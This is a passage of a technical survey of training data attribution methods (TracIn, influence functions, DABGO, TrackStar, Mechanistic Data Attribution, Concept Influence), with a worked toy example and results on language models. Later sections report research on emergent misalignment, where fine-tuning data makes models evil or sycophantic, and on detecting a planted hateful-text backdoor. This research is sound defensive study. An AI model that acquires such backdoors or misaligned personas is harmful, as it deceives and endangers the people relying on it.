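| Projected gradients (TrackStar) | 3.9 | 10.3 | 61.7 | 60.6 |
| DABGO | 133.8 | 76.7 | 98.3 | 470.7 |

Word overlap found the most influential single example on Wikipedia, where generated sentences often repeat phrases from the training data. DABGO did better with larger groups, especially on Gutenberg, where the influence of style may be spread over many passages. Using both the ascent and descent copies also helped. For the top three Wikipedia examples, the change was 101.2% with both, compared with 83.4% for ascent alone and 22.5% for descent alone.

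The test somewhat favours DABGO, because both the test and DABGO measure the effects of brief further training and ignore the direction of those effects. Berdoz and colleagues therefore also removed the 20, 50 or 100 examples that each method ranked highest for four generated Gutenberg passages, and retrained the model. Removing DABGO's choices raised the loss on the passages more than removing the other methods' choices. Four passages are too few to establish how general this advantage is.

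DABGO stores nothing for each training example, but every query requires two full passes over the training data. That is feasible for the 230 million tokens of the Wikipedia set but impractical for a corpus of trillions of tokens. As with TracInCP, a passage that was never in the training data can receive a high score.

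## One small training run scored by every method

A model with two weights and three training examples is small enough that we can compute every method's scores by hand. The model predicts $w\cdot x=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, and its loss is half the squared error. Example A has input $(1,0)$, example B has input $(0,1)$, and both have target 1. Example C is a copy of A. The query has input $(1,1)$ and target 2, so the model answers it correctly when the weights add up to 2.

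Training starts from $(0,0)$ with a learning rate of 0.5 and makes one pass, with one example per step:

| Step | Prediction before the step | Shift | Weights after | Query's loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | (0, 0) | 2 |
| A | 0 | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) | 1.125 |
| B | 0 | (0, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| C | 0.5 | (0.25, 0) | (0.75, 0.5) | 0.281 |

C causes half the shift that A did, because the model has already learned part of what the two copies teach. In the table of scores below, a positive number always marks a helpful example:

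| Score | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn, at every step | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Reduction in squared distance to the final weights | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| Unrolled differentiation | 0.1875 | 0.375 | 0.1875 |
| Exact trajectory-specific removal | 0.219 | 0.5 | 0.219 |
| Influence function at the final weights | 0.094 | 0.375 | 0.094 |

Just before the step on B, the query's gradient is $(-1.5,-1.5)$ and the gradient of B is $(0,-1)$. TracIn multiplies their dot product, 1.5, by the learning rate to give B a score of 0.75. Unrolled differentiation estimates how much the query's loss would rise if B were left out. Leaving out B lowers $w_2$ by 0.5, and the step on C does not change that difference. The query's gradient at the final weights is $(-0.75,-0.75)$, so the estimated rise in loss is $0.75\times0.5=0.375$.

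The influence function uses B's gradient of $(0,-0.5)$ at the final weights. Only one of the three examples constrains $w_2$, so the average loss has a curvature of $1/3$ along $w_2$ and $2/3$ along $w_1$. The score is $\frac13\times0.75\times0.5\div\frac13=0.375$, which matches the score from unrolled differentiation by coincidence. For A, the influence function gives half the unrolled score.

### Why A leads in the history and B in the counterfactual

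A leads in the scores that describe what happened during training because it came first, when the query's loss was highest and the weights were furthest from their final values. B leads in the scores that estimate what removal would change, because C is a copy of A and B has no copy. If A is removed, the step on C shifts $w_1$ by 0.5 instead of 0.25, which makes up for half of A's missing shift. If B is removed, no other example moves $w_2$.

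TracIn cannot account for this replacement. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023) attributes this to a hidden additive assumption that prevents TracIn from modelling retraining correctly. Here, the assumption is that removing A leaves the shifts from B and C unchanged. The final weights would then be $(0.25,0.5)$, and the query's loss would rise by 0.5 rather than the actual 0.219.

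The unrolled scores are closer, but still too low. They predict the change in the weights exactly because this model's curvature is constant. The remaining error comes from approximating the query's loss as linear. In a neural network the curvature changes, which adds another error. Deng and colleagues found that this error grows with the learning rate and the number of later steps.

A's lead over B in TracIn also depends on the order of the examples. If B comes first, B scores 1.0, A scores 0.75 and C still scores 0.25. Over all orders, B averages 0.79 and each copy averages 0.60. The final weights are $(0.75,0.5)$ in every order, so the effect of removing an example does not depend on the order.

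*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists TracIn's ability to give duplicates different scores as an advantage. The step-by-step version does this, giving A four times the score of its duplicate C, but the checkpoint version gives both the same score.

Removing both copies, A and C, raises the query's loss by 0.844, which is almost twice the sum of their separate effects and more than the effect of removing B. None of the single-example scores measures this joint effect. If A and C are copies of one web page, that page had the largest effect on the query. An investigator measuring the page's effect should therefore remove its copies as a group.

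*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) finds TracIn more intuitive than influence functions but considers it hard, perhaps impossible, to say which is better in principle, and leaves the choice to experiments. But an experiment needs a reference to compare the methods against. In this example, the influence function does better if the reference is the order of the training examples by removal effect, and TracIn does better if it is each example's share of the fall in loss during the run.

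### Training until every example fits

Suppose training keeps cycling through A, B and C until the weights reach $(1,1)$. The model then fits every training example exactly, and the query's loss is zero. All the training gradients are also zero, so every influence score is zero. Yet retraining from $(0,0)$ without B gives the weights $(1,0)$ and raises the query's loss from 0 to 0.5.

Unrolled differentiation also gives zero. It measures the effect of a small change in the weight that the loss gives to B, and with enough training a small change makes no difference. If $s$ is that weight, then after ten passes

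$$w_2=1-\left(1-\frac s2\right)^{10}$$

This is 0.999 for $s=1$, 0.944 for $s=0.5$, 0.401 for $s=0.1$ and 0 when B is absent. The tangent at $s=1$ is almost flat, so it does not show the drop near zero.

Rubinstein and Hopkins correct for leverage by dividing by $1-h$, but this does not help either. B alone determines $w_2$, so B's leverage $h$ is 1 and the corrected estimate is zero divided by zero.

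The historical scores remain informative. Over the whole run, the shifts from A add up to 0.667 and those from C to 0.333, both in $w_1$, while the shifts from B add up to 1 in $w_2$. From a log of these shifts, a reader could therefore see that B supplied the entire value of $w_2$. TracIn still ranks A first, with 1.10 for A, 0.95 for B and 0.28 for C. B's contribution is so clear in the log only because no other example moves $w_2$, whereas many examples move every weight in a large network.

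### Changing the coordinates

The same model can store its two weights in a different form. For instance, it could store

$$u_1=\frac{w_1+w_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad u_2=\frac{w_2-w_1}{\sqrt2}$$

This rotates the coordinates by 45 degrees. If the inputs rotate in the same way, the model makes the same predictions, and SGD follows the same path. The recorded shifts look different, though:

| | A | B | C |
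|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in $(w_1,w_2)$ | (0.5, 0) | (0, 0.5) | (0.25, 0) |
| Shift in $(u_1,u_2)$ | (0.354, −0.354) | (0.354, 0.354) | (0.177, −0.177) |

In the original coordinates, a search for the examples that moved the second weight finds only B. After the rotation, the same search ranks A and B equally. The query's prediction is $\sqrt2\,u_1$, so the movement of $u_2$ does not affect it. TracIn, the reduction in squared distance and the influence function stay the same because a rotation preserves lengths and angles.

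Krzyzanowski notes that parameter-shift attribution works in the coordinates of individual neurons. To study a concept that a network represents as a pattern across several neurons, an investigator would have to compute "virtual" shifts along the matching direction, each a weighted sum of many recorded shifts. This requires the complete log, because a list of the largest shifts would omit some of the terms. The investigator also needs to know the direction in advance.

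Neurons are a less arbitrary choice than the weights of this linear model, because each neuron applies a nonlinear function to its own weighted sum of inputs. Adam also scales each parameter separately, so rotating the coordinates would change the training run.

Rescaling a single weight affects more of the methods. Suppose the model stores $v=2w_2$ and halves $v$ before using it. Its predictions don't change, but every gradient with respect to $v$ is half the gradient with respect to $w_2$. The table shows the same one-pass run in both forms. A's scores stay the same because A affects only $w_1$.

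| Score | A | B, using $w_2$ | B, using $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the shift | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Reduction in squared distance | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| TracIn at the final checkpoint | 0.094 | 0.188 | 0.047 |
| Influence function, exact | 0.094 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Influence function, damping of 0.1 | 0.082 | 0.288 | 0.170 |

The same change of units moves B above A in squared distance and below A in checkpoint TracIn. Shifts in $v$ double, so squared distances along it quadruple. TracIn multiplies two gradients, and both halve, so its score falls to a quarter.

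TracIn uses the dot product of two gradients, which assumes that training takes SGD steps in the current coordinates. Its score falls because an SGD step on $v$ would change the model's predictions less than a step on $w_2$. Multiplying the recorded shift by the query's gradient instead leaves the score unchanged, because the shift doubles and the gradient halves. Recorded shifts are therefore safer than recomputed gradients when the optimizer was not plain SGD.

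The exact influence function does not depend on the units because the Hessian changes along with the gradients. Fisher, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical and Computational Guarantees for Influence Diagnostics*, state the general rule for new parameters $\theta'=M\theta$, where $M$ is any invertible matrix. If $I(z)=-H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z)$ is an example's influence on the parameters, then

$$I'(z)=M\,I(z)$$

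The estimated movement thus changes in the same way as the parameters. The query's gradient changes in the opposite way, with $\nabla'\ell(q)^\top=\nabla\ell(q)^\top M^{-1}$, so the product of the two stays the same. Damping breaks this invariance because it adds the same constant to every direction, whatever its units. With a damping of 1, B's score would fall below A's in the rescaled model, at 0.029 against 0.038. Influence scores for neural networks nearly always include damping, so they lack the full invariance of the exact formula.

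### The methods side by side

The table compares the main methods. "Later steps" means the training steps that come after an update on the example.

| Method | Question it answers | Needs a query? | What to keep | Main cost | Treatment of later steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | How would the final model respond to slightly more or less weight on this example? | Yes | Final model and training data | One gradient per example, plus the curvature | Replaces them with a move to a nearby minimum |
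| TracIn, every step | How much did updates on this example lower the query's loss? | Yes | Weights and mini-batches at every step, unless the query is known in advance | One gradient for each use of an example, and one per step for the query | Leaves them out |
| TracIn, checkpoints | How much would updates on this example at the checkpoints lower the query's loss? | Yes | Checkpoints, learning rates and training data | One gradient per example at each checkpoint | Leaves them out |
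| Unrolled differentiation | How would this run respond to slightly more or less weight on this example? | Yes | Everything needed to replay the run | Three to five training runs per query with MAGIC | Follows them with a linear approximation |
| Trajectory-specific removal | What would this run have produced without this example at this step? | Only to measure the result | Everything needed to replay the run | One replay per removal | Follows them exactly |
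| Parameter-shift attribution | Which examples moved this weight most? | No | Every example's shift at every step | Storage for one number per weight for each use of an example | Leaves them out |
| Distance to the final weights | Which examples moved the model towards the end point of training? | No | Checkpoints, learning rates and the order of the data | One gradient per example scored | Uses only their end point |

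The choice of method often depends on what the investigator has kept. Wei and colleagues distinguish people who can rerun the training algorithm, people who have checkpoints or other records of the run, and people who have only the final model. The last group can still use an influence function if they have the training data.

Either TracIn or influence functions can need more computation, depending on the setup, so published comparisons can seem to conflict. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* describes TracIn as needing less computation than influence functions because it doesn't use the Hessian, though it takes a lot of memory. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* describes methods that follow training, including TracIn, as needing more computation than those that use only the final parameters. TracIn with ten checkpoints needs ten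 gradients per training example, while an influence function needs one. But if the influence function requires a separate inverse-Hessian calculation for each query, that can take longer than computing the additional gradients.

### How far methods agree on language models

Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, measured how much twelve methods agree on real language models. They grouped the methods by the information that each one uses:

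| Information | Methods |
|---|---|
| Gradients | Plain dot product, dot product of unit-length gradients, dot product of Adam-adjusted gradients, influence function |
| The model's internal states | Final state of the last token, average final state, summary of attention patterns |
| Embeddings from a separate model | Two text-embedding models |
| Shared words | BM25, TF-IDF, Jaccard similarity |

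They fine-tuned seven base models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on each of five datasets covering general instructions, mathematics, code, reading comprehension and fact tracing. For each of the 35 resulting models, they compared the methods on 1,000 random training documents.

Three kinds of measure show how closely the methods agree. Representational alignment is high if two methods treat the same pairs of documents as similar. Functional alignment is the rank correlation between two methods' scores for all the documents, averaged over queries. Cross-method predictability is how accurately the difference between one method's scores for two documents predicts which of them another method ranks higher, tested on 2,000 random pairs per query. Guessing gives an accuracy of about 0.5.

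Groups of methods that used the same kind of information generally agreed more with each other than with other methods. Predictability was consistently above 0.75 only within such a group. Between groups, it exceeded 0.65 only for word overlap and text embeddings. The rank correlation between gradient methods and text embeddings was negligible. This pattern was fairly stable across models and datasets. Schoenegger and Roth arranged the methods into a tree by how much they agreed, and trees from different models and datasets had average correlations of 0.71 to 0.80, depending on the measure.

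Agreement within the gradient group was uneven. The influence function had a negligible rank correlation with the gradient dot products, although its representational alignment and predictability were high. On the general instruction data, the accuracy for Adam-adjusted gradients and the influence function was 0.56, 11 to 20 percentage points lower than on the other datasets.

The weak rank correlation fits the results of Li and colleagues, who found almost no agreement between exact one-step and inverse-Hessian rankings. It is still surprising, because Schoenegger and Roth approximated the influence function with the DataInf formula, and Wei and colleagues had found DataInf scores almost identical to dot products. Schoenegger and Roth used different models and tasks from Wei and colleagues, which may explain the difference.

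Schoenegger and Roth conclude that two methods can disagree about the full ranking but agree about the relative importance of individual documents. They suggest that this could explain why methods with uncorrelated rankings performed similarly in earlier benchmarks. But their test of predictability does not establish that the methods agree, because they fitted a separate predictor for each query, and each predictor could learn to reverse the first method's order. Two exactly opposite rankings would therefore reach an accuracy of 1.

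For a single query, an accuracy of 0.75 corresponds to a Kendall's $\tau$ of about 0.5 or −0.5. If accuracy is high for most queries but the average correlation is near zero, the two methods probably agree on some queries and rank the documents in reverse order on others. An investigator could then replace one method with the other only if they knew, for each query, whether to reverse its ranking.

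Schoenegger and Roth recommend that anyone who uses a fast method to pre-select documents for a slower one should choose both methods from the same group. The results cast doubt on using word overlap to choose candidates for an influence function, which Grosse and colleagues tried.

The study includes no retraining, so it measures how much the methods agree but not how accurate they are. It also leaves out unrolled differentiation and parameter-shift attribution, and its gradient scores come from a single set of weights instead of a sum over training. All the models used LoRA on the attention layers only, so agreement might differ if the scores covered all of a model's parameters.

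A similarity search and a gradient comparison use some of the same information. Li and colleagues show that the dot product of two examples' features is the exact effect of one artificial training step, which raises the model's output on the training example whatever its label. In the three-example model, the query's input has a dot product of 1 with each of A, B and C, so a similarity search ranks all three equally. Gradients also depend on the errors. After the single pass, the prediction is 0.5 too low on B and 0.25 too low on A and C, so a gradient dot product ranks B first.

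The measured behaviour can matter as much as the method. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels wrong, then searched for the wrong labels by estimating which training images harmed predictions on 5,000 trusted images. The table shows the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.2 for a random one:

| Method | Loss | Logit of the correct class | Hard margin |
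|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | 0.401 | 0.345 | 0.402 |
| TracIn | 0.349 | 0.602 | 0.468 |
| Influence function (LiSSA) | 0.535 | 0.421 | 0.587 |

The influence function clearly beats TracIn with the loss but clearly loses to it with the logit. Retraining without the 10% of images that TracIn ranked as most harmful raised test accuracy by 3.20 percentage points when the ranking used the logit, and by 1.06 points when it used the loss.

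On Qwen3-8B, the best measure depended on the kind of error. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the model on science questions, some with wrong answers and others with explanations from different questions. For finding wrong answers, methods that used the answer's logit or margin scored 0.64 to 0.94, while those that used the explanation's loss scored 0.11 to 0.13. For finding mismatched explanations, the gradient dot product scored 0.596 with the explanation's loss and 0.242 with the answer's margin.

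## Tracing neurons, attention heads and concepts with influence functions

An influence function works for any quantity that changes smoothly with the weights, not just the loss on a query. If that quantity measures one part of the model, the influence scores estimate which training texts strengthened or weakened that part.

### Induction heads

An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns by raising the probability of B after the sequence A B … A. For example, if a text contains "Mrs Dalloway" and later "Mrs" again, the head attends to the word after the first "Mrs" and makes "Dalloway" more likely. It relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which stores at each position the token that came before it. The induction head can then find an earlier position whose stored token matches the current one, and copy the token at that position.

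To detect induction heads, researchers give the model a sequence of random tokens twice in a row. Because the tokens are random, the model can predict the second copy only from the first. A head's prefix-matching score is the average share of its attention that goes to the token it should copy. In small language models, this score rises steeply over a short period early in training. Induction heads are a good test case because their function is known, there is an accepted way to measure them, and it is clear when they appear.

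### Mechanistic Data Attribution

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, adapt the influence function to a single component. An investigator chooses the component, whose weights are $\theta_c$, and a probe $f$, which measures how well the component does its job. The influence of a training text $z$ is

$$I(z)=-\nabla_{\theta_c}f(\theta)^\top H_c^{-1}\,\nabla_{\theta_c}\ell(z,\theta)$$

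where $H_c$ is the curvature for the component's weights alone, approximated with EK-FAC. A positive score means that extra weight on $z$ would raise the probe.

For an induction head, the probe uses repeated random tokens and measures how much the head's own output adds to the logit of the token it should copy. The component's weights are the query and key matrices, which determine which tokens the head attends to, and the value and output matrices, which determine what it outputs. For a previous-token head, the probe measures the share of attention that goes to the preceding token, and the component's weights include only the query and key matrices.

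Restricting the formula to $\theta_c$ reduces the computation but leaves out indirect effects. A text that improves the previous-token head also helps the induction head that relies on it, but the text's score for the induction head doesn't include this effect. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit. The formula also assumes that the model is at a minimum, but they apply it within the first 2,000 of Pythia's 143,000 training steps. The derivation is therefore a weak reason to trust the scores, and the support for them has to come from retraining.

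### Deleting and repeating influential texts

Chen and colleagues trained four Pythia models from scratch and scored every text from the period in which the strongest induction head formed:

| Model | Training steps | Texts scored | Texts deleted | GPU-hours for scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 1,000–1,999 | 1,024,000 | 100,000 | 11.6 |
| 31M | 0–1,199 | 1,228,800 | 120,000 | 14.0 |
| 70M | 0–999 | 1,024,000 | 100,000 | 16.8 |
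| 160M | 0–799 | 819,200 | 80,000 | 47.3 |

They then repeated the training with the same settings and data order but ignored the gradients of the highest-scoring texts, just under 10% of the total. The induction heads formed later or more weakly. In other runs, they inserted extra copies of high-scoring texts, and the heads formed sooner. Ignoring or inserting the same number of random texts had almost no effect. Previous-token heads responded in the same way.

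A stricter control tested whether the method had merely found texts with repeated phrases. The control texts matched the high-scoring ones in their repeated word pairs and triples, among other properties, but sped up the heads' development less. A probe that measured only where the head attended selected less effective texts than one that measured the head's output.

Texts chosen for one induction head also affected the others. In the 14M model, these texts' scores were about ten times as high for induction heads as for most other heads. In the 160M model, however, the same intervention weakened some heads, lowering one head's induction score by 0.26, and strengthened others. Someone who tracks only one head could therefore mistake a transfer of its role to other heads for the loss of the mechanism.

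### What the influential texts caused

The heads eventually reached similar scores with or without the influential texts. Chen and colleagues call the deleted texts necessary for the heads' development, but the texts affected only when the heads formed, not whether they formed. In the 14M model, the top 10% of texts accounted for at most half of the total positive influence, so the remaining texts still had a strong positive influence. The induction score rose noticeably even when the researchers masked 95% of the texts in the critical period.

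The individual texts were also interchangeable. Replacing the influential texts from steps 1,400 to 1,500 with influential texts from earlier or later in training worked better than replacing them with random texts. In another test, Chen and colleagues had a language model extract patterns from 2,000 high-scoring texts and write programs to generate new texts with the same patterns. Adding the generated texts raised the final induction scores of the four models by 10–16%. It is therefore more accurate to attribute the effect to a pattern that many texts share than to any particular document.

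Preventing induction heads therefore requires removing the pattern. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) trained two-layer models with 3 million parameters and gave zero weight in the loss to a set of tokens that mostly completed repeated pairs. This almost entirely prevented the heads from forming. Giving the same tokens four times their normal weight made the heads appear sooner, and the models often had three instead of one or two.

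Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, similarly trained a billion-parameter model while masking from the loss every token that an induction head could predict, which was 31.7% of the training data. Only one of the 128 heads they tracked ever had a prefix-matching score above 80%, compared with 12 in a normally trained model. Masking the same number of tokens at random had no such effect. After 5,000 steps, accuracy at repeating random tokens was 93.7% with normal training, 93.5% with random masking and 13.3% with targeted masking.

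Timing also matters. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) reports that giving repeated patterns extra weight during a critical period makes induction heads form sooner, but doing so too early can delay or prevent them. This is compatible with the finding that the texts are interchangeable, because Chen and colleagues changed the source of the replacement texts but still used them during the critical period.

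Chen and colleagues also argue that their interventions show a causal link between induction heads and in-context learning, the ability to learn from information in the prompt. They measured this ability by how much lower the loss is late in a text than near its beginning, and found that it rose and fell with the heads. But Şahin and colleagues found that a very similar measure mostly reflects copying. They tested their models on 34 tasks that require new answers, such as naming a country's capital after seeing other countries and capitals. When the examples in the prompt did not include the correct answer, the model with little training in copying scored 22.1% and the normal model 15.1%. The interventions on Pythia are therefore good evidence about copying, but not about in-context learning in general.

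### Concept Influence

Many concepts do not belong to any one head or neuron. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, use a direction in the model's activations as the target instead. Let $a_\ell(x)$ be the vector of activations at layer $\ell$ when the model processes $x$, and let $v$ be the direction in which this vector moves when a concept is present. For "evil", an investigator can find $v$ by subtracting the average activations during normal answers from those during malicious ones. The product $v^\top a_\ell(x)$ measures how strongly the concept is present, and the influence of a training example on it is

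$$I_v(z)=-\nabla_\theta\left(v^\top a_\ell(x)\right)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\ell(z,\theta)$$

Here a positive score means that extra weight on $z$ would strengthen the concept. Kowal and colleagues leave out the minus sign.

The formula still needs a test input $x$, but it no longer scores how well the model predicts each word of an answer. In one example, a model's answer gave violent advice about revenge and mentioned identity checks and privacy. The ordinary influence function linked this answer to groups of training examples about legal terms and tax relief, while Concept Influence linked it to groups about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

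Two simpler scores avoid gradients altogether. If we replace $H^{-1}$ with the identity matrix and ignore how the weights connect activations on different texts, the score becomes $-v^\top\nabla_{a_\ell}\ell(z)$. Kowal and colleagues relate this to Projection Difference:

$$v^\top\left[a_\ell(x_z,y_z)-a_\ell(x_z,y'_z)\right]$$

where $x_z$ is the training prompt, $y_z$ the training answer and $y'_z$ the answer that the model would have given by itself. Vector Filter keeps only the first term. It therefore measures whether the concept is present in a training example, even if the model already gives such answers and would learn little from it. For 1,000 examples, the times were:

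| Method | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Vector Filter | 57 |
| Projection Difference | 142 |
| Influence function | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 |

The last two figures do not include estimating the inverse Hessian.

### Filtering data and retraining

The main tests concerned emergent misalignment, in which training on bad answers in a narrow field makes a model behave badly in unrelated ones. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B on biased opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or faulty solutions to school mathematics problems. Half of each dataset was normal answers. They ranked the examples by score, removed the highest or lowest, retrained the model and had another language model rate how evil or sycophantic the retrained model was.

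Concept Influence separated harmful from harmless data better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. For Qwen2.5-7B, training on only the 10–20% of examples ranked as most harmful could produce a more evil model than training on the whole dataset. Training on the full insecure code dataset gave an evil score of about 1 out of 100, while training on a selected subset gave a score roughly ten times as high.

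The two faster methods worked well when the training data resembled the test questions. Projection Difference was the best at reducing Qwen's sycophancy after training on opinions or medical advice. But on the mathematics data, Vector Filter sometimes failed completely to find the examples that made the model evil. A wrong calculation has little obvious connection to evil, so its effect may be visible only in the gradients.

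Kowal and colleagues also tried the methods on OpenAssistant, a collection of human-written conversations, 2–3% of which are toxic. Fine-tuning on all the English conversations raised the instruction-following score of Qwen2-7B from 38 to 67, but raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on the 5% that Vector Filter ranked as safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. The lower evil score may come partly from training on less data. Concept Influence did slightly worse than the ordinary influence function when the researchers kept very little of the data, and better when they kept more than 10%.

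Another study shows why a concept's presence in a text is weak evidence of influence. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for directions that cause misalignment. Amplifying one of them in Gemma 3 27B made 62% of its answers misaligned. They then searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated such directions, and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers based on the same content did.

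A high Concept Influence score also doesn't show where a concept came from. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) found in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* that directions for traits such as evil form within the first 0.22% of OLMo-3-7B's pretraining and can still steer the finished model. Fine-tuning examples with high scores therefore probably strengthen a direction that already exists.

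### Choosing a probe in advance

Krzyzanowski's parameter-shift method found neurons linked to words such as "war" without anyone choosing the words beforehand. Mechanistic Data Attribution and Concept Influence require an investigator to know what to measure, so they can miss a mechanism nobody suspects. But they can detect an update that a search for large shifts misses because it is spread thinly over many weights. The dot product with the probe's gradient adds up all the small changes.

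A probe also makes it possible to trace attention heads. The word counts in *Training Process Transparency through Gradient Interpretability* revealed nothing about them, but the induction probe directly measures a relationship between tokens. Retraining on altered data can also test what the resulting scores predict. Neither Krzyzanowski's experiment nor ExPLAIND's on grokking included such a test.

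An investigator with a complete record of the training run can combine the two approaches by choosing a probe $f$ after training and summing $\nabla f(\theta_t)^\top\Delta_t(z)$ over the steps that used $z$. This is TracIn with the probe in place of the query's loss, and it estimates how much the actual updates from $z$ strengthened the component.

Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, try to reduce how much an investigator must know beforehand by starting from a behaviour, refusal, instead of a known component. They fit a linear formula that predicts refusal from 75 internal features of Llama-3.2-3B, then measure how one training step on an example would change the formula's coefficients. Retraining without examples that mainly affected unintended features improved accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points. However, the formula is a crude summary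 of the model. On harmful prompts, its predictions of refusal were correct 67.3% of the time, compared with 62.6% for always guessing the more common outcome.

Kowal and colleagues also ran a small test with a planted backdoor. They trained a 33-million-parameter story model to produce hateful text after a trigger, then compared versions of the model to find features that only this training had introduced. They used these features as concept directions to rank the training examples, without giving the method the trigger. The area under the precision–recall curve was 0.946, compared with 0.5 for a random ranking. But the comparison required a copy of the model from before the backdoor training and a separate set of clean data, which someone investigating an unknown backdoor may not have.

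## What high-scoring examples turn out to be in language models

An attribution method always produces a ranking, even if its top examples had no effect on the output. In the first searches of pretraining data, researchers read the top-ranked documents and judged whether they looked relevant. Later studies tested the rankings by training models on altered data, which gives better evidence of whether the top examples affected what the model learned.

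### Text that states a fact and text that changes the model

Using EK-FAC, Grosse and colleagues found that the most influential texts were related to the query more abstractly in larger models than in smaller ones. Surprisingly, they also found that influence fell to nearly zero when the key phrases appeared in the opposite order.

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used the same method to compare factual recall with reasoning. They studied two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and scored 5 million pretraining documents for 40 factual and 40 simple mathematical questions per model. They found the answers to 55% of the factual questions in the 500 highest-ranked documents with the smaller model, and 30% with the larger. For the mathematical questions, they found the answer twice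 with the smaller model and never with the larger. Missing data does not fully explain the low counts for mathematics, because a search of part of the collection found intermediate results for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions in documents ranked below the top 500.

The top documents for mathematical questions more often showed a method. Twenty of the questions asked for the slope of a line through two points. Documents that explained this calculation in code or formulas were among the top 100 for 16 of these questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger. A document's scores for two questions of the same mathematical type also tended to be similar, which was not true of most factual questions. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models apply procedures learned from many documents instead of retrieving answers. The rankings fit this conclusion, but the researchers could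 not retrain either model without the documents to test this. They also acknowledge that their sample might have missed rare documents that were much more influential.

Whether a document states a fact is a separate property from how much it affects the model's answer. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) measured both properties in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, using a method called TrackStar. It rescales each gradient using the optimizer's record of squared gradients, projects it to fewer dimensions, applies a curvature correction and scales the result to unit length. The correction also reduces the weight of gradient components that all queries of one kind share, such as those produced by the wording of a question template.

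"Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining" studies an 8-billion-parameter model trained on C4, a collection of web text. The researchers scored all 365 million passages for each of 5,415 facts, and the stored gradients took up 87 terabytes. They compared this method with BM25, a text search that ranks passages by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight, and with Gecko, which compares text embeddings.

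The mean reciprocal rank in the table measures how high the first passage stating the fact ranks. It is 1 if that passage always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. The last column shows the average change in the fact's probability when Chang and colleagues took one more training step on each of the top ten passages separately.

| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Fact stated in top ten | Change in probability |
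|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| Gecko | 0.636 | 82.6% | +0.54% |
| Gradient dot product | 0.003 | 1.5% | +0.04% |
| Gradient cosine similarity | 0.252 | 39.3% | +1.95% |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | +2.11% |

BM25 was about twice as good at finding passages that state the fact, but TrackStar's passages changed the model two and a half times as much. Most of TrackStar's improvement over the plain dot product came from scaling the gradients to unit length, which kept long, irrelevant passages from dominating the rankings.

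Part of the gap between the two measures probably comes from the one-step test, which starts from the finished model. If the model has already learned a fact from the sentences that state it, those sentences produce small gradients, and another step on them changes little. The test therefore measures how much the model can still learn from a text, which may be little even if the model learned the fact from that text during training. Chang and colleagues suspect that this saturation occurs for very common facts.

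For moderately common facts, close to 40% of TrackStar's top ten passages stated the fact, and another 40% contained at least part of one of the names involved. Some gave indirect support. For a question about a Dutch poet's native language, the top passage said he was born in Amsterdam. Others may have made the answer more likely in general, since 62% of the passages contained at least part of the answer. A few were plainly noise, such as a podcast description that ranked first for the fact that Cadillac began in Detroit.

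### Removing a property and searching for it again

Reading the top-scoring passages can't show whether the model learned from them. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues therefore first identified data that a model had learned from, then checked whether attribution methods could find those data.

In one experiment, researchers removed every sentence with a chosen property, such as a grammatical pattern, from the training set. They trained one model on all the data and another on the filtered data. If only the first model learned the pattern, the removed sentences had probably taught it. They then scored the first model's training sentences and counted how many of the top ten had the property.

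The models had the GPT-2 architecture and trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. To test grammar, the researchers used pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". If $s^+$ is the correct sentence and $s^-$ the incorrect one, they ranked each training sentence $z$ by

$$\Delta I(z)=I(z,s^+)-I(z,s^-)$$

The subtraction removes influence that the two sentences share, for instance because both mention a boy.

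Filtering had a clear effect on grammar. With 5.6 billion tokens, accuracy on words such as "anymore", which normally need a negation, fell from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy on the word order of questions such as "Which girls ran?" fell from 58.7% to 44.5%.

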